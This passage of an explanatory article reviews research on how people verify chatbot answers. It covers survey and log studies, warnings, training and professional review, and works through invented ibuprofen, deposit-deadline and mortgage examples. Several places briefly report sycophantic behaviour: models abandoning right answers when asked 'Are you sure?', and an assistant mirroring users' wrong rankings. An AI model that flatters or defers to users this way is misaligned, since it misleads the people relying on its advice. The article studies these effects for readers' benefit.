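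The studies above support supplying more facts, but they give only indirect evidence for this check. Bean, Ramaswamy and their colleagues wrote the fuller descriptions themselves, so they did not test whether a list of assumptions would help a lay user notice what was missing. Which? sensibly advises people to define their question and refine it after the first answer, but its tests did not measure whether this improved the advice.

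A user who **asks what is missing** relies on the chatbot to identify which facts matter. Models sometimes ask for missing facts without being prompted. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, 37% of the free replies asked the patient at least one direct question, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers counted these replies with a keyword search, so the figures are approximate. They also ended each exchange after the first reply, without answering the questions. They say the most important experiment missing from the field, including their own work, is one in which the patient replies with scripted answers.

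In the JAMA Network Open study, the models often failed to produce a complete list of possible conditions. A chatbot's questions are based on the conditions it has identified, so if it has missed a blood clot in the lung, it may not ask about a swollen leg. Asking the chatbot what else it needs to know takes little effort, but a reply of "nothing else" is weak evidence that nothing else matters.

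**Asking what would change the answer** avoids part of this problem, because the chatbot has to name conditions that the user can compare with their own situation. The tenant can recognise living with the landlord in a list of exceptions without having known that it mattered. The wording is also neutral, whereas a challenge such as "Are you sure?" can push a sycophantic model into abandoning a right answer. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, 60% of free replies made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, such as a blood glucose reading. Models can therefore produce such conditions without being asked, but this doesn't show that they name the right ones or that people notice when one applies to them.

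One participant in the Oxford trial tried something similar, apparently holding back a symptom until the chatbot suggested a condition, then using the symptom to test the suggestion. This checks the answer against a fact the chatbot wasn't given, which is rare in these checks. It is also risky when the problem is urgent, because leaving out the symptom may make the first answer wrong.

**Taking the other side** is meant for slanted descriptions. If the tenant starts a new chat and asks as the landlord, any tendency to agree with the user should favour the landlord and bring out the objections to the tenant's case. The second answer may be just as one-sided, so the tenant shouldn't treat it as a verdict. It is useful for any facts the first answer left out, such as where the landlord lives. The closest experimental evidence comes from Palod and colleagues' study, which found weak evidence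 that two-sided arguments help people reject wrong answers.

Medical questions have no opposing party, but a user can ask once with a friend's opinion and once without it. Ramaswamy and colleagues made essentially this comparison and found that the opinion mattered mainly in borderline cases and that the advice nearly always stayed within acceptable limits. A changed answer therefore suggests a close decision more than an error. If the symptoms could be serious, a changed answer is a reason to follow the more urgent advice or to call a nurse.

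Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested a longer instruction, which told the model to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone should examine the patient. With it, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable advice in 90% of the 60 cases, compared with 74% to 87% in the other formats. But this was a single run, and the gain over the best other format was two cases. The instruction also can't supply a fact the patient never mentioned.

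## How often do people check, and do they check the right answers?

A check catches an error only if someone uses it on a wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a user checks 30% at random with a method that catches 60% of errors. On average, the user would check 30 of the wrong answers and catch 18, or 18% of all the errors. The user would catch more if they could tell which answers needed checking, but fewer if the wrong answers looked the safest.

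### What people say they do

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified its answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. Most (95.4%) were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy, and 44.7% were quite or extremely confident. Four in five said they had noticed a chatbot giving inaccurate information in the previous 30 days, but the survey could not count errors they missed.

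The most common checks were searching online, looking at the chatbot's sources and reading what other people had said on the internet. The least common were comparing chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was. Yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 77% said the same of legal advice.

The 94.7% includes both people who check nearly every answer and people who check one in fifty. On average, respondents rated their agreement with "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" at 3.41 out of 5. They agreed almost as much (3.12) that they don't check unless the information seems obviously false.

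Other surveys have found quite different rates. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, collected written answers from 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Among those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. But some who said they verified everything also said they accepted AI summaries uncritically.

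People also misjudge how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), an average of 2.3% of people predicted that they would use AI for five simple tasks, but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it. The study didn't measure checking, but it is a reason to be cautious about what people report about both their use of AI and their checking of its answers.

### What the records show

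*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how people replied to chatbots in two collections of real conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. Users had shared one collection publicly, and the other came from people who had agreed to release their chats. A language model sorted 368,644 replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. It labelled a reply "checking" if the user asked for support or confirmation, "challenging" if the user disputed the answer, and "accepting" if the user carried on without doing either. Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of these replies.

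This is consistent with the 94.7%, because one figure counts replies and the other counts people. For example, someone who questions one answer in four would fit both figures.

The 28.7% is also a poor estimate of how often people check. The records don't show whether a user clicked a link, searched elsewhere or rang a pharmacist, and a user who did so and then continued the conversation counts as accepting the answer. The records also leave out every answer that got no reply, so someone who reads a dose and closes the window isn't in the data, whether they then take the medicine or check the leaflet.

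Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it can lead a chatbot to abandon a right answer, and challenges count even when the user is wrong. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checking and challenging labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the labeling model missed.

Users questioned the answers in some conversations much more than in others. In the most heavily questioned tenth of longer conversations, they checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. Conversations that began with a technical problem (14.0%) or a request for information (12.4%) were more likely to be in this group than those that began with a writing task (5.2%). A user can run faulty code and see it fail, but can't test most medical or legal advice this way.

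The closest figure for how often people check health advice from chatbots comes from a survey by Yun and Bickmore (Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2025). Of 297 people recruited online, 63 had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 had cross-checked what they were told, and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. With only 63 people, the true cross-checking rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 30%, even if they were typical of chatbot users.

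Experiments also suggest that people often ignore evidence they could easily open. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study ignored the links they were given.

### Do people check the wrong answers more?

None of these figures measures whether people chose the right answers to check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this in *The Decision to Verify*. They had 199 people answer six factual questions each with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could use any other source, every question had a web search button, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

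Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people questioned it further, opened another AI tool or visited an ordinary web page. Checking depended on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Afterwards, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, but at most 54 had opened web pages for some questions and not others. Some may have found every question hard enough to check, but there was little sign that people picked out the doubtful answers.

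People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. The table uses the study's statistical models to show how several factors changed the odds that a person would agree with the chatbot. The first three rows compare a person one standard deviation above average on that factor with an average person. The last row compares a warm chatbot, which used emojis and began with "Amazing question!", with a neutral one.

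| | Odds of agreeing when the chatbot was right | Odds of agreeing when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| More familiar with the topic | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| Thought the question harder for a chatbot | × 0.21 | × 0.15 |
| Warm chatbot | × 1.9 | × 2.1 |

Each factor moved agreement in the same direction whether the chatbot was right or wrong. People who doubted that a chatbot could handle the question rejected more wrong answers, but also rejected so many right ones that their overall accuracy was slightly lower. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. The effect on right answers was nearly as large and just missed statistical significance, so warmth may simply make people agree more in general.

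Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so this was a hard test of web searching. For example, bottlenose dolphins were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, but many pages list Asian elephants instead.

People who used other AI tools more were more accurate overall, and the paper suggests consulting another AI as a strategy. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than on the questions where they used them less. People who consult several AIs may therefore be more accurate for some other reason. The sample was also unusual, because most people who started the study dropped out when asked to install the tracking extension.

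### What prompts a check

People's main reasons for checking an answer are that a mistake would have serious consequences, that the answer looks odd, or that they know something about the subject. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said they checked more when an error would matter, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge.

**High stakes** are the most useful trigger for a novice to check an answer, because they don't depend on noticing an error. If errors are spread evenly and 30% of a user's questions are important, checking only those questions covers 30% of the errors. That is the same share as checking an equal number at random, but those errors would do the most harm. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% said a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. However, a user has to recognise the stakes, and participants in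 the Oxford trial tended to underestimate how urgent their symptoms were.

People who check only when an answer looks odd will miss errors that look normal. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents who had noticed invented or false output said they recognized it by its poor quality, but that figure doesn't cover the errors they never noticed. The wrong labetalol dose in Warren and colleagues' experiment would have looked ordinary to someone who had never taken the drug.

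Prior knowledge can help people spot an error in an answer that looks normal, but the people who most need to check have the least of it. Ryser and colleagues conclude that errors can go undetected when a person knows little and the answer shows few signs of trouble. However, in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers.

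A chatbot on an organisation's own website may give people even less reason to check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The correct information was elsewhere on the same website, but a customer needed a reason to look for it. Blanchard and colleagues note that little research has yet examined how an organisation's branding affects users' judgement.

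### Do warnings help?

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things a warning might change: whether people suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. Most experiments measure only reliance. If a warning makes people rely less on AI, they may have found its errors or only become more suspicious of everything.

In the studies reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how closely they followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. The Princeton thesis on legal advice found no significant effect even on trust.

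Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three stronger measures in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They gave 400 people AI advice on two tasks, answering questions from a US law school admission test and estimating numbers from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and others got advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each measure reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test. But the measures generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI, and in some conditions people became more confident after relying on it wrongly.

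More specific warnings seem to work better. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, people who read about where an AI tended to fail became better at spotting its errors in three kinds of task. For the tenant with the unprotected deposit, "this chatbot often misses exceptions for lodgers" would be far more useful than "AI can make mistakes". But someone has to discover the weakness first, and the warning may become outdated when the model changes.

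### Does it help to decide first?

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing because they make people think before accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions and found that they can reduce overreliance. Biswas and Lin note that these steps take more effort.

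Users who decide before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. A disagreement can then prompt a check, but it doesn't show who is right. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants always answered before seeing any advice, but many still gave up right answers when all the AI advisers were wrong, and many kept wrong answers when the advisers disagreed.

It also helps to leave the user's first answer out of the question, because the chatbot may adopt it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their value for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The assistant tended to mirror the users' wrong rankings. Lessons in prompt writing significantly reduced this, but users' errors still appeared in the advice.

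A first guess is useful only if the person has something to base it on. Someone who has never heard of labetalol can't sensibly estimate a starting dose and would do better to find its leaflet.

### Can people learn to check better?

Short lessons can make people more suspicious without making them better at finding errors. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave a randomly chosen group of high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not significantly reduce that share. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text did make students reject more of the correct suggestions.

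A longer lesson with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, where they practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

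| | No workshop | Workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a prompt that left out information | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a well-written prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

Pupils in the workshop group became more selective mainly about the poor prompts. A general warning does not produce this selective doubt. The difference in follow-up questions was large (0.8 standard deviations). The workshop group also judged the correctness of the chatbot's answers better and scored modestly higher on the problems.

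The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The poor prompts mostly produced vague or incomplete responses, which are easier to recognise than a false statement in a complete answer. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, and nobody has shown that its effects last beyond two days or carry over to adults asking about a prescription.

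Two hours of training is not much if the benefit lasts, because people do it only once, but checking takes time with every answer. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contained something worth checking, so even a well-trained user has to leave most of them unchecked.

### Do people who know more about AI judge themselves better?

People who know more about AI may be worse at judging how well they have done with it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people using ChatGPT overestimated their performance whatever their level of skill, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it more.

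In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated how many of six test questions they had answered correctly. On average, their estimates were too low by 0.93 questions for those who had not used AI, 0.53 for those who had used it without extra help, and 0.60 for those given feedback designed to make them reflect on their own thinking. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so neither the AI nor the feedback clearly changed how well people judged themselves.

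Part of the difficulty is that most AI-literacy scales rely on self-ratings. In a review of 16 scales cited in *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), 13 asked people to rate their own ability and only three tested it. Someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may overrate their test score for the same reason. Training can also raise self-ratings. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a model being trained rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4), but trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

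People's self-ratings only sometimes predict what they do. Among Clerc and colleagues' pupils, views of AI and of their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they scored. Yazan and colleagues' participants rated their familiarity with seven AI terms and topics. Those with higher ratings checked no more often and were not significantly less likely to agree with a wrong answer. But when the chatbot was wrong, they found the right answer more often, with the odds rising by about half for each standard deviation in familiarity. Knowing about AI may therefore help people weigh conflicting evidence once they have it.

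## Which claims in a medical, legal or financial answer can a person settle?

Nobody can check everything a chatbot says, so it helps to know which claims a lay user can settle. Settling a claim here means finding out whether it is true from a leaflet, a statute or the right person, without relying on the chatbot. The three answers below are invented, but the rules that apply to them are real. Each answer includes some claims that take two minutes to look up and some that can't be settled by looking them up.

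### May I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?

Suppose a woman in England takes perindopril for high blood pressure and wants ibuprofen for a sore knee. A chatbot replies that she can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, but no more than six in 24 hours. It adds that ibuprofen can interfere with blood pressure treatment, that taking it with perindopril for a few days is fine, and that the knee is probably strained and doesn't need a doctor.

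| Claim | Check | Who or what settles it | What stays unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No more than six tablets in 24 hours | Find the limit in the leaflet | The leaflet for her own tablets | Whether she should take less |
| Ibuprofen can interfere with blood pressure treatment | Look up both medicines | The leaflets and the National Health Service (NHS) website | How much it would affect her |
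| A few days are fine with perindopril | Show a pharmacist a full list of her medicines and conditions | A pharmacist, or a doctor who has her kidney results | How her body will react |
| The knee is strained | None at home | Nothing she can look up; a clinician can examine it | The cause, until someone does |
| It doesn't need a doctor | None at home | Nothing she can look up; a nurse or doctor can give a judgement | Whether it will get worse |

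The dose limit is the easiest claim to settle. The official leaflet, emc's *Boots Ibuprofen 200mg Tablets*, is free to read online and gives the same limit as the chatbot, six tablets in 24 hours, for no more than ten days unless a doctor advises otherwise. But a person has to read the leaflet for the tablets they have. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* sets the limit for 400 mg tablets at three in 24 hours, so someone who followed the chatbot and took six of those would take twice the maximum.

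The interaction is also in the leaflet, but she could easily miss it. A search for "perindopril" will find nothing because the leaflet refers to "ACE-inhibitors such as captopril". She may not know that perindopril is an ACE inhibitor. She can look up perindopril instead, since the NHS's *Taking perindopril with other medicines and herbal supplements* lists ibuprofen among the medicines to tell a doctor about.

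A medicine's absence from the list doesn't show that it is safe to combine with ibuprofen. The Boots leaflet does not mention diuretics (water tablets), which many people take for blood pressure, although the leaflet for another brand of ibuprofen, also on emc, does. The omission matters because ibuprofen, a diuretic and a drug such as perindopril can together damage the kidneys. Doctors call this combination the triple whammy. *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan* cites an analysis of more than two million people in which those exposed to all three types of drug had about twice the risk of acute kidney injury.

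Staying within the ten-day limit doesn't remove that risk. *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors and diuretics* (2025) describes earlier work in which the anti-inflammatory was the last of the three drugs added in 65% of cases. In those cases, kidney injury began after a median of 6.5 days. The injury is uncommon, at about nine cases per 1,000 people a year in another study the paper cites, but a person taking a water tablet would want to know about it before buying ibuprofen.

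None of these pages tells her whether she can take ibuprofen. The leaflet advises anyone on other medicines to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, and the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* advises people on blood pressure medicines to tell their doctor. She can therefore find out that the chatbot skipped a step when it said "fine", but not whether its answer was wrong. A pharmacist may be stricter than the leaflet. In a training dialogue from CHSS eLearning's *Heart Education Awareness Resource and Training through eLearning (HEARTe)*, a customer asks for the strongest ibuprofen in the shop. The assistant asks what else she takes, and the pharmacist then refuses the sale and suggests paracetamol. The dialogue is made up, so it doesn't show how often pharmacies do this, but it shows how a routine question can bring out a fact that a customer didn't think to mention.

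She may not need an answer. The NHS recommends that people who can take paracetamol try it before ibuprofen, because ibuprofen can cause more side effects.

She can't look up the diagnosis or its urgency, because no document describes her knee. She also can't test them by taking the tablets and seeing whether the pain goes away. The leaflet warns that ibuprofen can hide signs of infection such as fever and pain, so feeling better wouldn't show that the knee was only strained.

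### How long do I have to sue a landlord over a deposit?

The legal example is set in California because its courts publish unusually full guides for people without lawyers. Suppose a tenant moved out of a flat in San Jose on 31 March 2026 and the landlord has kept the $2,000 deposit without explanation. A chatbot replies that the landlord had 21 days to return the money or list the deductions. It adds that the tenant has four years from the end of those 21 days to sue, until 21 April 2030, because the lease was in writing. It also replies that the tenant can claim up to $6,000 in small claims court and will probably win.

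| Claim | Check | Who or what settles it | What stays unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The landlord had 21 days | Read the courts' guide to deposits | The guide and the statute it links to | Whether the landlord had a good reason to need longer |
| The limit for a written contract is four years | Read the statute, and check its date and the state it covers | Section 337 of the Code of Civil Procedure | Whether this claim counts as one on the contract |
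| The last day is 21 April 2030 | Ask which period applies and when it began | A lawyer, or a judge if the landlord objects | The exact date, until one of them decides |
| The claim is worth up to $6,000 | Add the deposit to twice the deposit | The guide and a calculator | Whether the judge will award the extra |
| The tenant will probably win | None | Nobody before the hearing | All of it |

California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California* settles the first claim and most of the fourth. It gives the 21-day rule and says that if the landlord kept the deposit in bad faith, a judge may award up to twice the deposit on top of the deposit itself. The tenant could therefore claim up to $2,000 + $4,000 = $6,000, well under the $12,500 limit for an individual in small claims court. The guide also covers an exception that the chatbot left out. If repairs are unfinished after 21 days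 for a good reason, the landlord can send an estimate, then send receipts within 14 days after the work is done.

The four-year rule is just as easy to find. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 337* gives the text, a link to the state's official copy, and the date the publisher last compared the two, 3 August 2026. The rule covers "any contract, obligation or liability founded upon an instrument in writing" and applies only in California.

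The date of the deadline is much harder to settle, because several rules might fit the same dispute. Santa Clara County Superior Court, which covers San Jose, publishes a table of small claims time limits that gives four years for a written contract and two for a spoken one. But a statute also requires the landlord to return a deposit, and the table gives three years for "liability created by statute" and one year for an action to impose a penalty under a statute. A tenant can read every line correctly and still not know which one covers a deposit, or whether the extra money for bad faith counts as a penalty. If the landlord is a public body, the tenant may first have to file a claim with that body within six months or a year.

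The court's table cites the rule on written contracts as section 337(1), but the current statute labels the section's parts (a) to (d). A tenant who searched for "337(1)" might think the chatbot or the court had made a mistake, although the four-year limit is the same.

The tenant can avoid most of this problem by suing early. If one year is the shortest period in the table that might apply to a private landlord, a claim filed well before 21 April 2027 should be in time under any of these readings. The tenant then doesn't need to know whether the chatbot's 2030 date is right.

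Waiting would be risky, because the court won't warn anyone that time is running out. Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Lawsuit Information* tells readers, "You have to check the time limit yourself." The court doesn't check whether a case was filed on time, but the other side can have a late case dismissed, and the person who sued doesn't get the filing costs back. California Courts' *Deadlines to sue someone* calls the limits "fact specific" and advises anyone in doubt to talk to a lawyer.

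People may not think to check a specific number in an answer. For a 2024 Stanford Law School report, students watched 43 people use ChatGPT, Bard or Bing Chat to deal with an imaginary eviction notice in autumn 2023. Some participants who said they didn't trust the tool still seemed to accept specific facts, such as the number of days an ordinance required, which is one of the easiest claims for a tenant to look up. Those chatbots are long out of date.

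Under guidelines from San Francisco Superior Court, staff can usually explain court deadlines and how to compute them, but they can't give the tenant an opinion about who will win. A lawyer can, but that opinion is only a prediction.

### Should I pay down a 5% mortgage or invest the money?

Suppose a homeowner in the US has $10,000 in savings and a 5% mortgage with more than ten years left. A chatbot says that paying the money into the mortgage would save $6,289 in interest over ten years, while a share fund returning 7% a year would earn $9,672. It recommends the fund, because someone investing for ten years can wait for prices to recover from any fall.

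| Claim | Check | Who or what settles it | What stays unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying down the mortgage saves $6,289 | Redo the sum and ask the lender about charges | A calculator and the loan agreement | Whether the homeowner will keep the mortgage for ten years |
| Investing at 7% earns $9,672 | Redo the sum | A calculator | Whether the fund will return 7% |
| The fund returns 7% a year | Read the fund's documents | The documents, for past returns and fees only | The next ten years |
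| The homeowner can ride out falls | Imagine losing $3,000 next year | Only the homeowner, and only in part | What they would do when it happened |
| Investing is the better choice | Ask an adviser for a view | Nobody in advance | Anything that depends on the two rows above |

The arithmetic uses one formula for both options:

gain = 10,000 × (1 + yearly rate)¹⁰ − 10,000

At 5%, this gives 10,000 × 1.6289 − 10,000 = $6,289. At 7%, it gives 10,000 × 1.9672 − 10,000 = $9,672. Anyone with a spreadsheet can confirm both figures. The 5% figure assumes that the homeowner keeps making the same monthly payments after paying the lump sum, and that the lender adds interest once a year. US lenders usually calculate interest monthly, which would raise the saving to about $6,470.

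The homeowner can learn more by redoing the calculation with figures other than 7%, which shows how much the recommendation depends on that figure. Repeating the calculation with 7% can't show whether 7% was sensible.

| What the fund does | Gain after ten years | Compared with saving $6,289 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns 7% every year | $9,672 | $3,380 more |
| Returns 7%, less a 1% yearly fee (about 6%) | $7,908 | $1,620 more |
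| The same, with 15% tax on the gain at the end | $6,722 | $430 more |
| Returns 4% every year | $4,802 | $1,490 less |
| Returns 7% in nine years and loses 30% in the other | $2,869 | $3,420 less |

Ordinary fees and taxes therefore remove most of the fund's advantage, even if the 7% turns out to be right. One bad year, whenever it comes, turns the advantage into a loss of about the same size. The saving on the mortgage is much more certain, because the loan agreement fixes the rate or at least states how it can change. The chatbot compared a near-certain figure with a hopeful one as if they were equally reliable.

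Tolerance for loss is not a fact that anyone can look up. A homeowner may feel calm about a 30% fall while reading about it and still sell in a panic when it comes. Money paid into a mortgage is also hard to get back in an emergency, so the answer depends on what other savings the person has, which the chatbot didn't ask about. A human adviser can ask such questions, and the homeowner can check who the adviser is before answering them. In the US, it takes four steps:

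1. Ask for the adviser's full name, the name of the firm and the adviser's CRD number, which identifies them on US registers.
2. Search for them on Investment Adviser Public Disclosure, a free website run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, or on BrokerCheck, which covers people who sell investments. The record lists current registrations, past employers, and any customer disputes or disciplinary action that the adviser has had to disclose.
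3. Open the firm's brochure, called Form ADV Part 2, to find out what it charges and which conflicts of interest it has.
4. Contact the firm through the details on the register instead of those in an email or advert, because fraudsters sometimes use the names of real firms.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's register serves the same purpose and shows which services a firm has permission to offer. These registers provide some of the evidence that Goldman thought a novice could use, such as credentials and conflicts of interest. A person can use them to spot an impostor or an adviser with a long list of complaints, but not to confirm that a registered adviser is right about the mortgage.

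### Taking one question to a human

Each of the three answers leaves a few claims that a professional could settle, or at least judge better than the user. Asking about only those claims takes less of a professional's time than asking for a whole second answer, because the professional doesn't have to read a page of text, correct minor slips or explain what the leaflet covers. By contrast, physician Robert Wachter says in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI to decode their medical results* that he may spend the first ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment "talking the patient down from what GPT told them to do".

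| Narrow question | Who can answer it for free | What they may not be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I take perindopril and a water tablet. Can I take ibuprofen for three days? | A pharmacist | See her latest kidney results |
| What is the earliest deadline that could apply to my deposit claim? | A small claims advisor | Represent the tenant or promise that the date is right |
| Will you charge me for paying an extra $10,000, and will all of it reduce the loan? | The mortgage lender | Give a neutral view on investing it |

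The NHS also advises people in England to call 111 if they think they are having serious side effects. California law requires every county to give free individual help to people with small claims, according to Nevada County Superior Court's *Small Claims Advisor*. Nevada County's advisor can't represent anyone or prepare documents, and may also help the other side, such as a tenant's landlord. Services differ between counties, and San Luis Obispo Superior Court's *Small Claims Advisor Services* lists help with filling in forms and organising evidence. California Courts' *Resources for small claims cases* also lists law librarians, who help with legal research, and a tool for finding legal aid. For mortgage questions, US homeowners can find free or cheap housing counsellors through the federal housing department.

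A narrow question can leave out a fact that changes the answer, because the user decides what to include. If the woman with the sore knee doesn't mention her water tablet, the pharmacist, like the chatbot, may give advice that is right only for someone who doesn't take one. The pharmacist is more likely to ask about other medicines, but it is safer to bring a full list along with the question.

The evidence on how much time this saves is indirect and mixed. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash that interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The system gave the patients no individual advice, but wrote up each case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a doctor then edited and approved. This took the doctors less time than full consultations had taken in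 earlier research. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which draws on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a rural health system, reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. Preparation probably saves time only when there is little to correct, so there is reason to bring one claim instead of a long answer. Neither study tested patients who did this preparation themselves.

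### Do professionals catch the AI's errors?

No published experiment seems to have measured how many errors pharmacists, court advisors or financial planners catch when lay users bring them a chatbot's claims. The closest studies gave AI answers to doctors, and the results are less reassuring than one might expect.

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors each answered 18 patient messages using AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, epocrates reports. Only one of the 20 sent no replies containing errors, according to Medical Economics. Nobody had asked the doctors whether a particular claim was true. A patient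 who asks about one specific sentence gives the doctor a better chance of catching an error, though the study didn't test how much better.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied AI used as something closer to a second opinion. In their study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each received 16 exam-style questions. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and in this test used Meta's Llama-4 Scout model. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

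Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Readers can also use the published counts to separate the cases CORA got right from those it got wrong.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors right before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% |
| Doctors right afterwards | 90% | 34% |

When CORA was wrong, about half of the doctors' own answers were right, but only a third were still right after they had read CORA's answer. Whether doctors changed a right answer seems to have depended on the sources. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so the more convincing sources may have come with harder questions. Still, the result suggests that an AI answer with plausible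 citations can mislead a specialist as well as a lay reader.

A user who wants an independent opinion should therefore ask the professional the question before mentioning the chatbot's answer, just as they would hide the first answer from a second AI. The professional may still change their answer after learning what the chatbot said. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors committed to an answer first, and many still gave it up after seeing the AI's. The user can avoid this by never showing the professional the chatbot's answer.

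The same counts include 219 decisions in which either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right and the other was wrong. CORA was right in 171 of them, or 78%, so it isn't safe to assume that the human is right when the two disagree. CORA's lead is partly because exam questions include every relevant fact and come from public collections that the model may have seen in training. A doctor who examines a patient has information that no written question contains. If a textbook can answer the question, however, a disagreement is a better reason to ask the professional what their answer is based on than to conclude that the chatbot was wrong.

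The professional may consult a chatbot too. *Guidance for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Community Pharmacy Practice*, a 2026 paper on pharmacists in Ontario, reports that patients already arrive with AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans, and that staff use both approved and unapproved AI tools at work. It suggests that most pharmacists probably use these tools uncritically. If a pharmacist asks the same model the patient's question, the patient gets the chatbot's answer again with a professional's authority behind it. Patients can guard against this by asking the pharmacist where the answer comes from and asking to see the entry in the medicine's official information.

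### What if there is no professional to ask?

All this advice assumes that the user can reach someone. Many can't, and experts disagree about what they should do.

Wachter, of the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots. He argues that because care is hard to afford and to get, AI advice is often better than the alternatives. In Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), he calls it "substantially better than nothing" and better than advice from a second cousin. He doesn't regard AI as a replacement for a doctor, and his argument is strongest for people who would otherwise get no advice. Laura Adams, an adviser to the US National Academy of Medicine, similarly argues in Scientific American that it is a mistake to compare chatbots with perfect care when the real alternative may be no care.

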